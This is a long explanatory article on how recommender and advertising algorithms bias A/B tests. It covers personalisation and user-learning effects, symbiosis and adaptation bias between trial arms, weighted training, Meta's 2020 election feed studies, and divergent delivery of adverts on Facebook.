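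Some bias remains because each person's history is part of the cluster's history. In a cluster of one, the design is CCD and the bias is the full personalisation effect. If recommendations responded in proportion to each person's share of the history, the bias in a cluster of 1,000 would be about a thousandth of that effect. The operator can reduce the bias further by leaving out a person's own history when choosing that person's recommendations. Some bias still remains, because the person's behaviour can influence other members' recommendations, and those members' behaviour then influences the person's recommendations.

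The clusters must not depend on the treatment. If the service regrouped users during the trial, people who had started watching award-winning films because of the labels might end up in the same cluster. Cluster membership would then reveal who had seen the labels, and the recommender would again treat the groups differently.

The design also assumes that user learning is the same whatever the recommender shows. This assumption, called additive separability, fails if people learn to trust the award label. Learning then adds 5 points when the recommender shows film A and nothing when it shows film B. A cluster that gets each film half the time would give an estimate of 2.5 points, which is wrong for both feeds.

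Because treated and control users share a cluster's recommendations, the design cannot measure the personalisation effect or the total effect. An operator who wants to measure them has to run a separate long A/B test with individual personalisation. Recommendations may be less relevant to some users because they suit the cluster rather than the person, but they may be more relevant to users whose own histories are too short to be informative. Personalising by cluster also makes it harder to identify an individual from the recommendations.

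### Evidence from Google's adverts

Google has measured the bias on a system that recommends adverts. In each of several CCD studies, it estimated user learning twice after a long period of treatment, first with personalisation on and then with it off. Switching personalisation off only during a measurement leaves what users have learned largely intact. Users had less time to learn before the first estimate, so the researchers adjusted it using learning curves from past studies.

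The difference between the two estimates is the part of the apparent learning that comes from personalisation. This difference was larger in studies where the recommender's information about the long-treated and newly treated groups differed more, and it had the same sign as the difference in information. Both results are expected if personalisation causes the bias.

The evidence is good but indirect. The researchers compared two successive periods instead of randomly assigning personalisation, so an error in the adjustment or another change between the periods could contribute to the difference. They also had to assume additive separability, which they supported by finding that different personalisation settings during the learning period led to similar estimates once personalisation was off. Google's measure of the difference in information is proprietary, so other platforms cannot use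 these results to predict the bias in their own tests.

The studies show that the problem exists on a large live system, but they did not test the new designs. Since 2024, no platform appears to have published a live test that freezes or swaps users' histories to measure the personalisation effect.

### Evidence from simulations

The researchers who proposed the three designs compared them in a simulated film service with 4,000 users. The users belonged to four equal clusters with similar tastes. Without labels, they watched an average of a quarter of the recommended films, whether or not the films had won awards. A label raised the chance of watching an award-winning film by 50 percentage points. Before the trial, ten rounds without labels gave the recommender an initial history for each user. In each of the trial's 50 rounds, the recommender showed each user one film, favouring the type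 they seemed more likely to watch based on their history.

Without labels, the recommender chose award-winning films half the time on average, so the immediate effect was half of 50, or 25 points. The simulated users never changed their preferences, so the correct estimate of user learning was zero. CCD gave a positive estimate. CCD-Switch, CCD-Freeze, the clustered design and CCD with personalisation switched off all gave estimates of roughly zero. CCD-Switch and CCD-Freeze also gave estimates of the personalisation effect that settled at the correct long-run value.

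The clustered design overestimated the immediate effect. Treated users watched more award-winning films, so the recommender showed more of these films to everyone in their cluster. For example, if award-winning films made up 70% of a cluster's recommendations, adding the labels would raise the watch rate by 35 points instead of 25.

Treated users' watch rates rose fastest with clustered recommendations, because the recommender learned from a whole cluster at once. The rates did not rise over time when personalisation was off. They rose more slowly under CCD-Switch and CCD-Freeze than under CCD, because the recommender showed the swapped and frozen users too few award-winning films.

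The simulation's conditions favoured the new designs. Tastes were constant, so frozen histories did not become outdated as they would in the film C example. The researchers had created the clusters, so they could match each swapped user with someone from the same cluster, whereas real platforms have to infer who is similar. The simulation also had no user learning, so it tested whether the designs avoid a false alarm, not whether they can measure learning and personalisation when both occur.

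### Forecasting the long-run effect

A second simulation included both and asked whether a short trial could predict their eventual size. The immediate effect was 5 units and stayed constant. The personalisation effect grew towards +1 and the user-learning effect towards −3, both along curves like the one that Hohnhold and colleagues found. Personalisation approached its final value three times as fast, with β at 0.075 per day compared with 0.025 for user learning. These settings give the following effects:

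| | Day 7 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Personalisation | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| User learning | −0.48 | −1.90 | −2.68 | −3.00 |
| Total | 4.93 | 4.05 | 3.32 | 3.00 |

In the first week, the recommender's response almost exactly offsets the change in users. An operator who looked only at the total effect would see a steady gain of about 5 and might expect it to last, but two fifths of it eventually disappears.

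Ordinary CCD would not help much, because it measures the sum of personalisation and user learning. That sum is −0.07 on day 7 and −0.95 on day 40, and it falls fastest around day 22. A single curve of the kind Hohnhold and colleagues used cannot fit this pattern, because it always changes fastest at the start. An operator who estimates the two effects separately can fit a curve to each and add the forecasts.

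In the simulation, 40 days of data were enough to forecast all three long-run effects with little error, even though user learning had by then reached less than two thirds of its final size. Forecasts from shorter trials were accurate for the immediate effect but much less accurate for user learning.

The researchers generated the data from the same curves they later fitted, so a real forecast could be much less accurate. Hohnhold and colleagues found their curves by changing the number and ranking of search adverts, and they report that changes to the user interface were much harder to model. A new award label is a user interface change, so a film service would need long trials of its own before relying on a forecast based on 40 days of data.

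## Platform tests before and after full rollout

A recommender that personalises with a fixed algorithm responds to each user separately, so even a small trial can include its whole response. Retraining and retuning, however, usually change what every user sees, in both arms. In the earlier example of an app with one shared model, 10% of users had their notifications removed and watched 10 minutes less than the control arm, although removing notifications from everyone would lower viewing by only 2 minutes.

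Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, call this kind of gap "algorithm adaptation bias". Let π₀ be the current version of a product, π₁ the new version and ρ the share of users who have the new version in the trial. D(π) stands for the conditions that develop once everyone has version π, including the training data, the content on offer and users' habits. D(ρ) stands for the conditions during the trial. The rollout effect τ* and the trial effect τ(ρ) are

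τ* = E[Y(π₁) | D(π₁)] − E[Y(π₀) | D(π₀)]

τ(ρ) = E[Y(π₁) | D(ρ)] − E[Y(π₀) | D(ρ)]

and the gap between them splits into one part for each version:

τ(ρ) − τ* = (E[Y(π₁) | D(ρ)] − E[Y(π₁) | D(π₁)]) − (E[Y(π₀) | D(ρ)] − E[Y(π₀) | D(π₀)])

In the example, users without notifications watch for 50.8 minutes during the trial and 58 after a full rollout, so the new version's part is −7.2. Users with notifications watch for 60.8 minutes during the trial and 60 when everyone has them, so the old version's part is +0.8. The bias is −7.2 − 0.8 = −8, which equals the trial's estimate of −10 minus the full-rollout effect of −2. Most of the bias comes from the new version because conditions in such a small trial are close to D(π₀).

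Training data are only one reason that a small test can give a different result from a full rollout. In a small test, a video that the new version promotes may never reach enough people to become popular, a multiplayer game may have too few treated players online at once, and creators have little reason to adapt their work to a ranking that few people see. These causes involve people's behaviour, so an operator could fix the training data and still misjudge the rollout.

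### Evidence from Roblox

Zheng and Zhao give two examples. In the first, the platform redesigned its thumbnails, the small pictures that represent each item in the feed, and launched them in two phases to different groups of users. The A/B tests before each launch showed no significant effect, but analyses after each launch showed a gain. In the second, changes to the ranking objective or model training produced small gains in trials and consistently larger ones after launch.

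This is weak evidence of adaptation bias. Zheng and Zhao publish no effect sizes or margins of error, and they don't explain how they estimated the effects after launch. If they compared usage before and after, the difference could be due to a seasonal rise, another new feature, or users getting used to the new design. A trial without a significant result may also have been too small to detect a real gain.

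They suggest that creators updated their thumbnails to suit the new format after its first release. If so, the updated thumbnails should have helped in the test before the second launch, unless creators were slow to change them, but that test also found nothing. Their other explanation is that content that looked good in the new format got more exposure and engagement, which led the recommender to show it more. They recommend checking which items gain exposure as a rollout grows, but report no such check for these cases.

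A trial can also make a new version look better than it is. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service whose users leave sooner if they get poor recommendations. Suppose people from two groups join in equal numbers, and the old algorithm makes good recommendations 75% of the time for group A and 25% for group B. Members of group A stay longer and make up three quarters of current users, so the average across users is 62.5%. A new algorithm changes the rates to 70.3% and 43.8%, which raises the average to 63.7% in a short trial. After a full rollout, group A's members leave sooner and group B's stay longer, and the average settles at 61.1% with 3.5% fewer users.

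In Ma's model, nothing in the system responds. A longer trial that also randomised new arrivals would reveal the loss, but a trial with more users would not. An operator who sees a different result after launch therefore needs to check whether the extra time or the extra users caused it.

### How shared training data link the arms

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises when two algorithms in a trial learn from each other's data. The total effect of an algorithm includes its effect on its own later training data, which continues after a full rollout, but not its effect on the rival algorithm's data, since the rival is no longer in use by then.

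In their model, the outcome for user i is

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + δ(zᵢ)M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the algorithm that serves the user and β is its basic performance. M is the number of items available, and δ is the benefit of each. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger when user j's behaviour is more informative about user i, and γ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is the value to algorithm zᵢ of data that algorithm zⱼ generated.

Suppose a new algorithm shows more newly published videos. Without training data, it would achieve 47 minutes of viewing a day, compared with 50 for the old algorithm, because some new videos are bad. But showing them produces data on which ones are good. A full set of training data from the new algorithm adds 10 minutes to either algorithm's result, while a full set from the old one adds only 4. Switching everyone to the new algorithm would therefore raise viewing from 54 minutes to 57.

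| Design | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout of each | 57 | 54 | +3 |
| Half of users treated, shared data | 54 | 57 | −3 |
| Half of users treated, separate data | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Half of clusters treated, shared data | 56.4 | 54.6 | +1.8 |

When the two algorithms share data, both learn from the same mixture, which is worth 7 minutes. The old algorithm benefits from the new one's exploration without showing its own users the bad videos, so an operator would reject the new algorithm when it should have been launched.

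### Separate data and clusters

In the separate-data design, which Brennan and colleagues call data-diverted, the experimenter randomises users as usual but trains each algorithm only on data from its own arm. The old algorithm therefore no longer learns from the new one's exploration. But each algorithm has half the data it would have after a rollout, and in the table the new algorithm loses 5 minutes as a result and the old one loses 2. The remaining error is 3 minutes, which is half the difference in value between the two algorithms' data.

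Unequal arms make this worse because the smaller arm's algorithm learns from fewer users. An operator can avoid that by comparing two small arms of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, but then both algorithms have little data. Zheng and Zhao say separate pipelines are also expensive to build, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) says it is often infeasible to isolate the two groups completely.

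A stricter version also splits the catalogue, so that treated users see one random half of the items and control users see the other. This prevents an item that becomes popular in one arm from spreading to the other. But splitting the catalogue adds a further error if one algorithm benefits more than the other from a large catalogue.

The clustered design keeps all the data in one pool but assigns clusters of similar users to the same algorithm. If most of the useful information about a user comes from the same cluster, each algorithm learns mainly from its own data. The table assumes that 80% of this information comes from the same cluster, which removes four fifths of the error.

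Randomising clusters instead of individual users makes estimates less precise. With N users in C equal clusters, Brennan and colleagues expect the margin of error to grow by a factor of roughly √(N/C), which is 100 for a million users in 100 clusters. This is the worst case, where the outcomes of all users in a cluster rise and fall together. If users vary independently within clusters, the increase is much smaller.

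To compare the designs, Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items, with 10 new items appearing in each of 100 periods. They tested recommenders in pairs, including one that chose at random and two that learned from users' behaviour. In the worst cases, an ordinary trial overstated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. All three alternative designs reduced the error on average. In the main comparison, splitting both users and items worked best and clustering worst, but clustering did not cause the opposite error, which comes from having less data. The ranking varied with the algorithms and with how strongly users' tastes were clustered, so the best design in this comparison may not be the best for a given platform.

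The field evidence comes from a large recommender, whose operator boosted recently published content in a randomly chosen quarter of countries. In control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people usually watched the same things as people in treated countries. In treated countries, such overlap made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if the shared model learned from treated countries' data which new content to recommend elsewhere. But the operator did not randomise the overlap between countries, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis is not rigorous proof. Videos could, for example, have spread between similar countries because people shared them.

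### Weighted training

Si proposes a method that trains two models but lets both use all the data. The operator first trains a separate model to estimate G(X), the probability that a record with features X came from the treatment group. If p is the treated share, each record then gets these weights:

Weight for the treatment model = G(X)/p

Weight for the control model = (1 − G(X))/(1 − p)

The operator updates both models with the weighted data, updates G, and repeats the process throughout the trial.

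Suppose half the users are treated, and long videos make up 60% of the videos that treated users see and 40% of those that control users see. Long videos then make up half of the pooled data. A record of a long video has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment group, so its weight in the treatment model is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a short video's weight is 0.8. After weighting, long videos make up 60% of the treatment model's data, as they would if everyone were treated.

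Training on separate data is equivalent to giving the model's own records a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0. This produces the same mixture of videos but discards half the records. Si proves that his weights have the smallest average square of any that recover the right mixture, which should keep random variation low. In the example, the effective sample size is about 96% of the full pool with his weights, compared with 50% for separate data.

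If the intervention changes how users react to a given video, as removing notifications might, G must also account for that reaction. Otherwise, the treatment model would still learn partly from the behaviour of users who have notifications.

Si tested the method on a simulated video service with 1.28 million users. The new ranking formula favoured long videos over short ones by giving less weight to whether people finish a video. The table shows errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points, over 100 trials. The last column shows how often a test at the 5% level found an effect when both arms had the same formula.

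| Training method | Average error, half treated | Spread of estimates | Average error, a fifth treated | Spread of estimates | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | +1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 | 0.1 | +1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Weighting removed most of the error, although G predicted which arm a record came from only slightly better than chance. Keeping the arms' data separate worked well on average when the arms were equal in size, but badly when only a fifth of users were treated. Users in that smaller arm also got recommendations that scored about 0.5% lower on the platform's own objective than those they would have got after a full rollout.

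The false positives arise because the usual margin of error treats each user as independent evidence, although everyone in an arm shares one model. If two models with the same formula learn slightly different things, all the users in one arm shift together, and adding more users does not average this out. With separate data, estimates varied about 15 times as much as the usual formula implied. Si calls for new ways to calculate the margin of error. For the other two outcomes, viewing time and finishing rates, weighting gave false positives in 9% and 11% of trials, so how often they occur depends on what the operator measures.

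Weighting also takes more computation because the operator has to train two recommenders and the model for G. Brennan and colleagues doubt that operators can easily estimate how likely each algorithm is to recommend each item. The benefit also shrinks as the two algorithms' choices diverge. If they never recommend the same items, weighted training uses only each model's own records, which is the same as training on separate data.

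### Larger treatment shares

A simpler remedy is to give the new version to more users. Zheng and Zhao recommend rolling it out in stages, including one where half of users have it, and checking whether the estimated effect grows.

This check can miss the model's adaptation entirely, because the difference between the arms changes with the treated share only if the adaptation helps one arm more than the other. In the notification example, the shared model adds 4 minutes to everyone's viewing when half of users lose their notifications, so the arms average 54 and 64 minutes. The difference is still −10 minutes, as it was when 10% lost them, so the operator would wrongly conclude that the model had not adapted.

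The averages do change, but if the operator increases the share over time, a seasonal rise could produce the same pattern. An operator with many separate markets could instead randomise the share across them. Suppose each market has its own model, and the operator removes notifications for 10% of users in some markets and 90% in others. Treated users in the 90% markets watch for 57.2 minutes, and control users in the 10% markets watch for 60.8. The difference of −3.6 is much closer to the rollout effect. Extending the trend to shares of 100% and zero gives 58 − 60 = −2. The operator needs enough markets for chance differences between them to average out.

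### Platforms shared by people and AI agents

*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* also uses several treatment shares to predict a full rollout, but on one platform over successive rounds. Here, some accounts belong to AI agents, and the operator doesn't know which. The aim is to estimate how treating every account would affect the humans.

The method needs a classifier that gives each account a probability of being human. The operator forms groups of accounts that differ in their average probability and in how often they received the treatment. In a group with human share q and treated share π, the treatment's immediate contribution to the average outcome is

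[τ_H q + τ_A(1 − q)]π

where τ_H is the immediate effect on a treated human and τ_A the effect on a treated AI agent. Comparing groups with different q separates the two. The operator also fits a term for the influence of other accounts, which depends on the platform's overall treated share and on average engagement in the previous round. Finally, the operator sets q to 1 and calculates how humans' engagement would develop if every account were treated and if none were.

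The researchers tested this on a simulated dating forum with 200 accounts, half of them bots. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote all the responses, and was instructed to be optimistic when playing a human and cynical when playing a bot. In each round, an account saw four discussion threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. The treatment replaced one thread with a story about a couple who had met on the site. Treating everyone raised engagement by 0.505 actions per round for human accounts and lowered it by 0.418 for bot accounts, so the average effect was 0.043.

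Ordinary estimates were close to zero, including one that used only the accounts most likely to be human. This suggests that much of the effect on humans came through the threads that everyone shared, and comparing treated with untreated humans would miss that part. The new method, with a classifier that mislabelled about 2% of accounts, had an average error of 0.037 over the 12 rounds of the trial.

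A more accurate classifier led to a larger error in the final round, −0.159 compared with −0.061. The researchers attribute this to less variation in the groups' estimated composition. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 10 runs of 200 accounts. The simulation is a limited test because a language model played the humans and the forum's rule for choosing threads never changed. The equation also assumes that other accounts' behaviour has the same influence on humans as on AI agents, which may be false on a real platform.

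### Meta's 2020 election experiments

An operator can also retune an algorithm in the middle of a trial for unrelated reasons, as happened during a study of the 2020 US election by academics and Meta employees. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithmic feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023).

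Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Guess told his university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) that there was limited evidence of any effect on political attitudes or on behaviour off the platforms. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* reports that Meta presented the findings as further evidence that its platforms' key features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

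Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group's feed differed from the usual one. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but had not reported these changes.

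Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to track views of more than a thousand news sources over about a year. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that gap.

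We can roughly estimate how much the emergency changes affected the comparison. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed during the study was 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24%, it would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, without them. The ordinary algorithm would then still have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less.

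This probably overstates the correction, since the drop in views of untrustworthy content began more than a third of the way through the experiment. It also assumes that the changes did not affect the chronological feed, which is doubtful because some of them affected more than ranking. For example, Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, and this could have changed which posts were available to either feed.

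Bagchi and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the comparison. They classified news by the reputation of its source, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users whom Meta had penalised at least twice for misinformation.

The period of lower views does not exactly match the period of the experiment, and a surge in election misinformation could also have affected the figures. The data cover views of news, not attitudes, so they cannot show whether the study's findings about attitudes would change.

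*Science*, which had published the original study, also published this criticism, along with Thorp and Vinson's editorial *Context matters in social media* (2024). The editors wanted to qualify the study's conclusions more prominently than a letter would, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that failing to mention the changes raises fundamental questions about the data's reliability.

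The emergency changes do not invalidate the random assignment. The trial still measured the effect of replacing the feed Facebook was running at the time, but it would be a mistake to apply the result to Facebook's ordinary feed. Meta could learn more by comparing the gap between the two groups before and after 3 November, although the news also changed after the election. Outside researchers would struggle to do this for individual changes, because the exact timing of most is not public.

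Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows researchers are studying its algorithm could change it to look better. Such a change would be a response to the experiment itself. They do not claim that Meta did this.

Even if the algorithm had not changed, the trial could not have measured the effect of giving everyone a chronological feed. The treated users' friends mostly kept the algorithmic feed, and publishers had no reason to write for a chronological one. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials of social media rely on assumptions that easily fail for effects on society as a whole. Small effects in such trials are therefore weak evidence that the effects on society are small.

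### What an old trial implies for an updated model

Repeating a trial after every update would be slow and expensive. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, study models that support human decisions in high-risk settings. They give conditions under which data from an earlier trial can determine, or at least bound, the effect of an updated model.

For example, suppose a hospital tests a model that advises doctors, and 75% of patients recover without it. An updated version would have given the same advice for 90% of patients, and 85% of those patients recovered when doctors used the old model. If the same advice leads to the same result, they contribute 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 percentage points to the updated version's recovery rate. The other 10% of patients could add 0 to 10 points. The updated version would therefore raise recovery by 1.5 to 11.5 points, and the hospital could conclude without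 another trial that it helps.

The limits are wide because the old model always gives the same advice for the same patient. Nobody in the trial received the updated version's advice where the two versions disagree, so a larger trial would not help. Randomising patients between several versions from the start would cover more of the advice that a future version might give.

Chen and Oberst also allow a model's effect to depend on how much its users trust it. If doctors trust the updated version less, they may ignore advice they would have followed before, and the 85% no longer applies even where both versions give the same advice.

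A recommender is a harder case than the hospital's model. Two versions will rarely produce the same feed of several hundred videos, so an operator who required identical feeds would learn almost nothing from the old trial. The hospital calculation also assumes that the advice for one patient does not affect another's recovery, but a recommender that retrains on shared data uses one person's behaviour to choose what others see.

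## Advertising tests in which the algorithm chooses each advert's audience

When an advertiser tests two adverts, the platform's algorithm chooses who sees each one. The platform usually reports results only for those people, whereas the platform tests described so far counted every user in each group. The intervention is the change of advert, and the algorithm's response is the change in who sees it.

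Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, describe how such a test works on Facebook and Instagram:

1. The advertiser submits adverts A and B and sets an audience, a budget and an objective, such as clicks or purchases.
2. The platform randomly assigns each user to A or B, so that nobody can see both.
3. Whenever it can show a user an advert, the platform holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on a model's predictions of how the user will react.
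4. If advert A wins the auction for a user assigned to B, the platform shows the next-best advert instead.
5. The platform compares the clicks or purchases that it can link to each advert.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but the auctions can then select different kinds of people from each. Marketing researchers call this "divergent delivery".

### A difference in clicks without a difference in response

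In an invented example, a bicycle shop tests advert A, which shows a racing bike, against advert B, which shows a bike with a shopping basket. The platform assigns 100,000 users to each advert, and half of each group are keen cyclists. Cyclists who see either advert click on it 6% of the time, and other people 2% of the time. The budget covers showing each advert once to 10,000 people.

The algorithm wrongly predicts that the racing bike will appeal mainly to cyclists and the basket mainly to other people. Suppose also that neither advert affects purchases, and that 3% of cyclists and 1% of other people buy something from the shop during the test.

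| | Advert A | Advert B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists among people who saw the advert | 80% | 30% |
| Click rate among people who saw the advert | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Purchase rate among people who saw the advert | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Purchase rate among everyone assigned | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The people who saw advert A would have clicked just as often on advert B, so the direct effect of the content on clicks is zero, even though advert A seems to attract more clicks and purchases.

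Comparing all users assigned to each advert gives the correct answer for purchases, because the assignment was random. For clicks, the same comparison gives 520 per 100,000 users for advert A and 320 for advert B. Submitting advert A instead of advert B therefore brings the shop 200 more clicks per 100,000 users. This is a total effect, and it comes entirely from the algorithm's choice of audience.

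### Evidence that delivery depends on content

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought adverts on Facebook to test how an advert's content affects who sees it. They advertised a bodybuilding site and a cosmetics site to the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget. Men made up over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding advert, and women made up over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics advert. When the adverts had a blank image and no text, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding advert's viewers and 40% of the cosmetics advert's, so most of the difference came from the content, mainly the image.

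When the researchers swapped the two images during a run, the proportions of men and women in the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had hardly changed. The researchers also made images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Among US users, the audience was still about 60% men for adverts with hidden images chosen to appeal to men, compared with about 45% for those chosen to appeal to women. This suggests that Facebook's software classified the images and chose audiences before anyone had reacted. An advertiser therefore cannot avoid divergent delivery by using only the first few hours of a test.

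An advert's budget also affected who saw it. When identical adverts ran with different budgets, the audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach.

The differences were also large for realistic job adverts. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitor jobs reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Facebook does not report race, so Ali and colleagues used voter records to build a target audience in which a user's region indicated their race. All the job adverts had the same target audience, budget and timing, so competition from other advertisers cannot by itself explain why they reached different groups of users.

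Later audits have compared pairs of similar adverts. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) gives the example of delivery-driver jobs at Domino's and Instacart. Pairing jobs with similar requirements helps to separate differences in delivery due to qualifications from those with other causes. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports evidence of racial discrimination in Meta's delivery of adverts for real schools. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) found that Google Search disproportionately showed a state government's adverts for small-business support to users whom Google had labelled male.

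Audits that infer people's race or gender may miss such differences, because mistakes in the inference can make delivery look more even than it is (*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, 2024).

These audits measure the algorithm's response, but not how much that response distorts a comparison of click rates. The distortion also depends on how differently the two audiences react.

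### Divergent delivery in randomised tests

Ali and colleagues ran separate adverts instead of using Facebook's testing tool, so their results did not show whether random assignment would prevent the problem. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, found that random assignment did not prevent it. In 2018, they used Facebook's tool to test 14 adverts for the City of Detroit, 12 of them for city jobs, and the adverts reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw adverts for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw adverts for patrol officers.

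These gender differences are modest, but the audiences could also differ in other ways. A platform may also have data on who has been reading about careers in policing, and it does not report results by such interests. Adjusting for gender would therefore not make the audiences comparable.

To show what this can do to a result, Braun and Schwartz imagine two types of user, Poets and Quants, and two adverts, Words (A) and Numbers (B). Let λ(x, A) be the lift of advert A for type x, meaning how much seeing the advert raises the chance of a response. Let π(x | A) be the share of type x in the audience that the algorithm selects for A. The measured difference between the adverts is

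Σₓ λ(x, A)π(x | A) − Σₓ λ(x, B)π(x | B)

From their definitions, we can split this into two parts:

Content = Σₓ [λ(x, A) − λ(x, B)]π(x | A)

Audience = Σₓ λ(x, B)[π(x | A) − π(x | B)]

The content part is the direct effect of changing the advert for A's audience. The audience part is zero if both adverts reach the same mix of people, which Braun and Schwartz call proportional targeting. In one of their examples, with lifts in percentage points, the mix is different:

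| Advert | Lift for Poets | Lift for Quants | Quants in audience | Average lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 19.98 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 23.54 |

Words works better for both types of user, but Numbers has the higher average because its audience contains more Quants, who respond more to either advert. The content part of the difference is +3.16 points and the audience part is −6.72, so Words appears to be 3.56 points worse. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. An advertiser could not detect this reversal, because the platform does not report which users are Poets and which are Quants.

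Braun and Schwartz also simulated 800 combinations of targeting and user behaviour, each with 15 audiences of 200,000 people. Divergent delivery caused no error when both types of user responded alike. When Quants responded three times as often as Poets, showing the Numbers advert to more Quants made it look better. When the types responded equally often overall but preferred different adverts, matching people to their preferred advert raised both results by the same amount, so the difference between the adverts did not change.

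The simulations show when errors can arise but not how common they are. Braun and Schwartz could not measure the error in a real test because that would require running the same test with divergent delivery switched off.

### How common it is and whether settings can prevent it

Burtch and colleagues used Meta's internal data to examine 181,890 A/B tests. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, one of them part-time. The team compared the adverts' audiences on 86 characteristics, including age, gender and 72 numbers that Meta's models use to summarise a user. In 22% of these comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. A quarter of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

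Both figures probably overstate divergent delivery. Some tests contributed as few as 30 sampled showings per advert. With samples that small, chance alone would produce a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation more than 40% of the time. Burtch and colleagues also counted repeated showings to the same person separately, which can make chance differences look significant. Many advertisers had also deliberately given the two adverts different audiences or budgets.

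In tests with matching objectives, audiences, budgets and bids, 14.4% of the gaps exceeded the threshold when the objective was purchases or similar actions, compared with 5.1% when it was awareness, which mostly means reaching many people. The audience an algorithm chooses should depend more on the advert when the algorithm is looking for likely buyers.

Burtch and colleagues then looked for awareness tests that also used a single still image per advert and showed it to each person about once. Only three recent tests qualified, and their audiences were balanced. Results were similar in another 17 tests from the previous two years and in a new test with five adverts and over 1.8 million showings. These results are encouraging, but the tests are few, and Burtch and colleagues do not claim that any settings guarantee balance.

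Braun and Schwartz had earlier called such claims conjecture at best. They pointed to tests by Orazi and Johnston that used the "reach" objective but still produced audiences that differed in age and gender. Burtch and colleagues attribute those differences to automatic placement, which let the algorithm choose where to show the adverts, such as on Facebook or Instagram. Ali and colleagues' nearly transparent adverts also used the reach objective, and their audiences still had different shares of men, so the objective alone does not ensure similar audiences.

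Another remedy is to show each advert to almost everyone assigned to it, which leaves the algorithm little choice. If the bicycle shop could afford that, both adverts would have a click rate of 4%. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comments affect readers of social media posts, combined this approach with equal budgets and simultaneous launches. The researchers also tried to show the advert to each person only once.

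Outside researchers can check balance only on the few characteristics that the platform reports. For Meta's tests, Burtch and colleagues recommend checking that no difference in age or gender is more than 1.5 times its standard error (a t-statistic of 1.5). They add that passing this check does not guarantee balance on other characteristics.

### Comparisons that remain valid

Meta also offers "Lift tests", which compare showing an advert with not showing it. The platform runs the same auctions for the treatment and control groups, but if the tested advert wins for someone in the control group, it is replaced with the next-best advert just before display. The algorithm therefore treats both groups alike. Across 3,204 such tests, Burtch and colleagues found gaps between the groups above a fifth of a standard deviation in only 0.16% of comparisons, and no evidence of imbalance overall.

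Showing the control group a placebo advert that goes through its own auctions makes the comparison invalid, because the algorithm chooses an audience for the placebo advert too. The Detroit test included two adverts for children's charities as controls. Women made up 57.0% of the audience for one and 50.8% for the other.

A Lift test measures an advert's effect on the audience that the algorithm finds for it. Because each advert gets a different audience, the difference between two adverts' lifts reflects their audiences as well as their content. The figures for Words and Numbers are lifts, and ranking the adverts by them gives the wrong order for both types of user.

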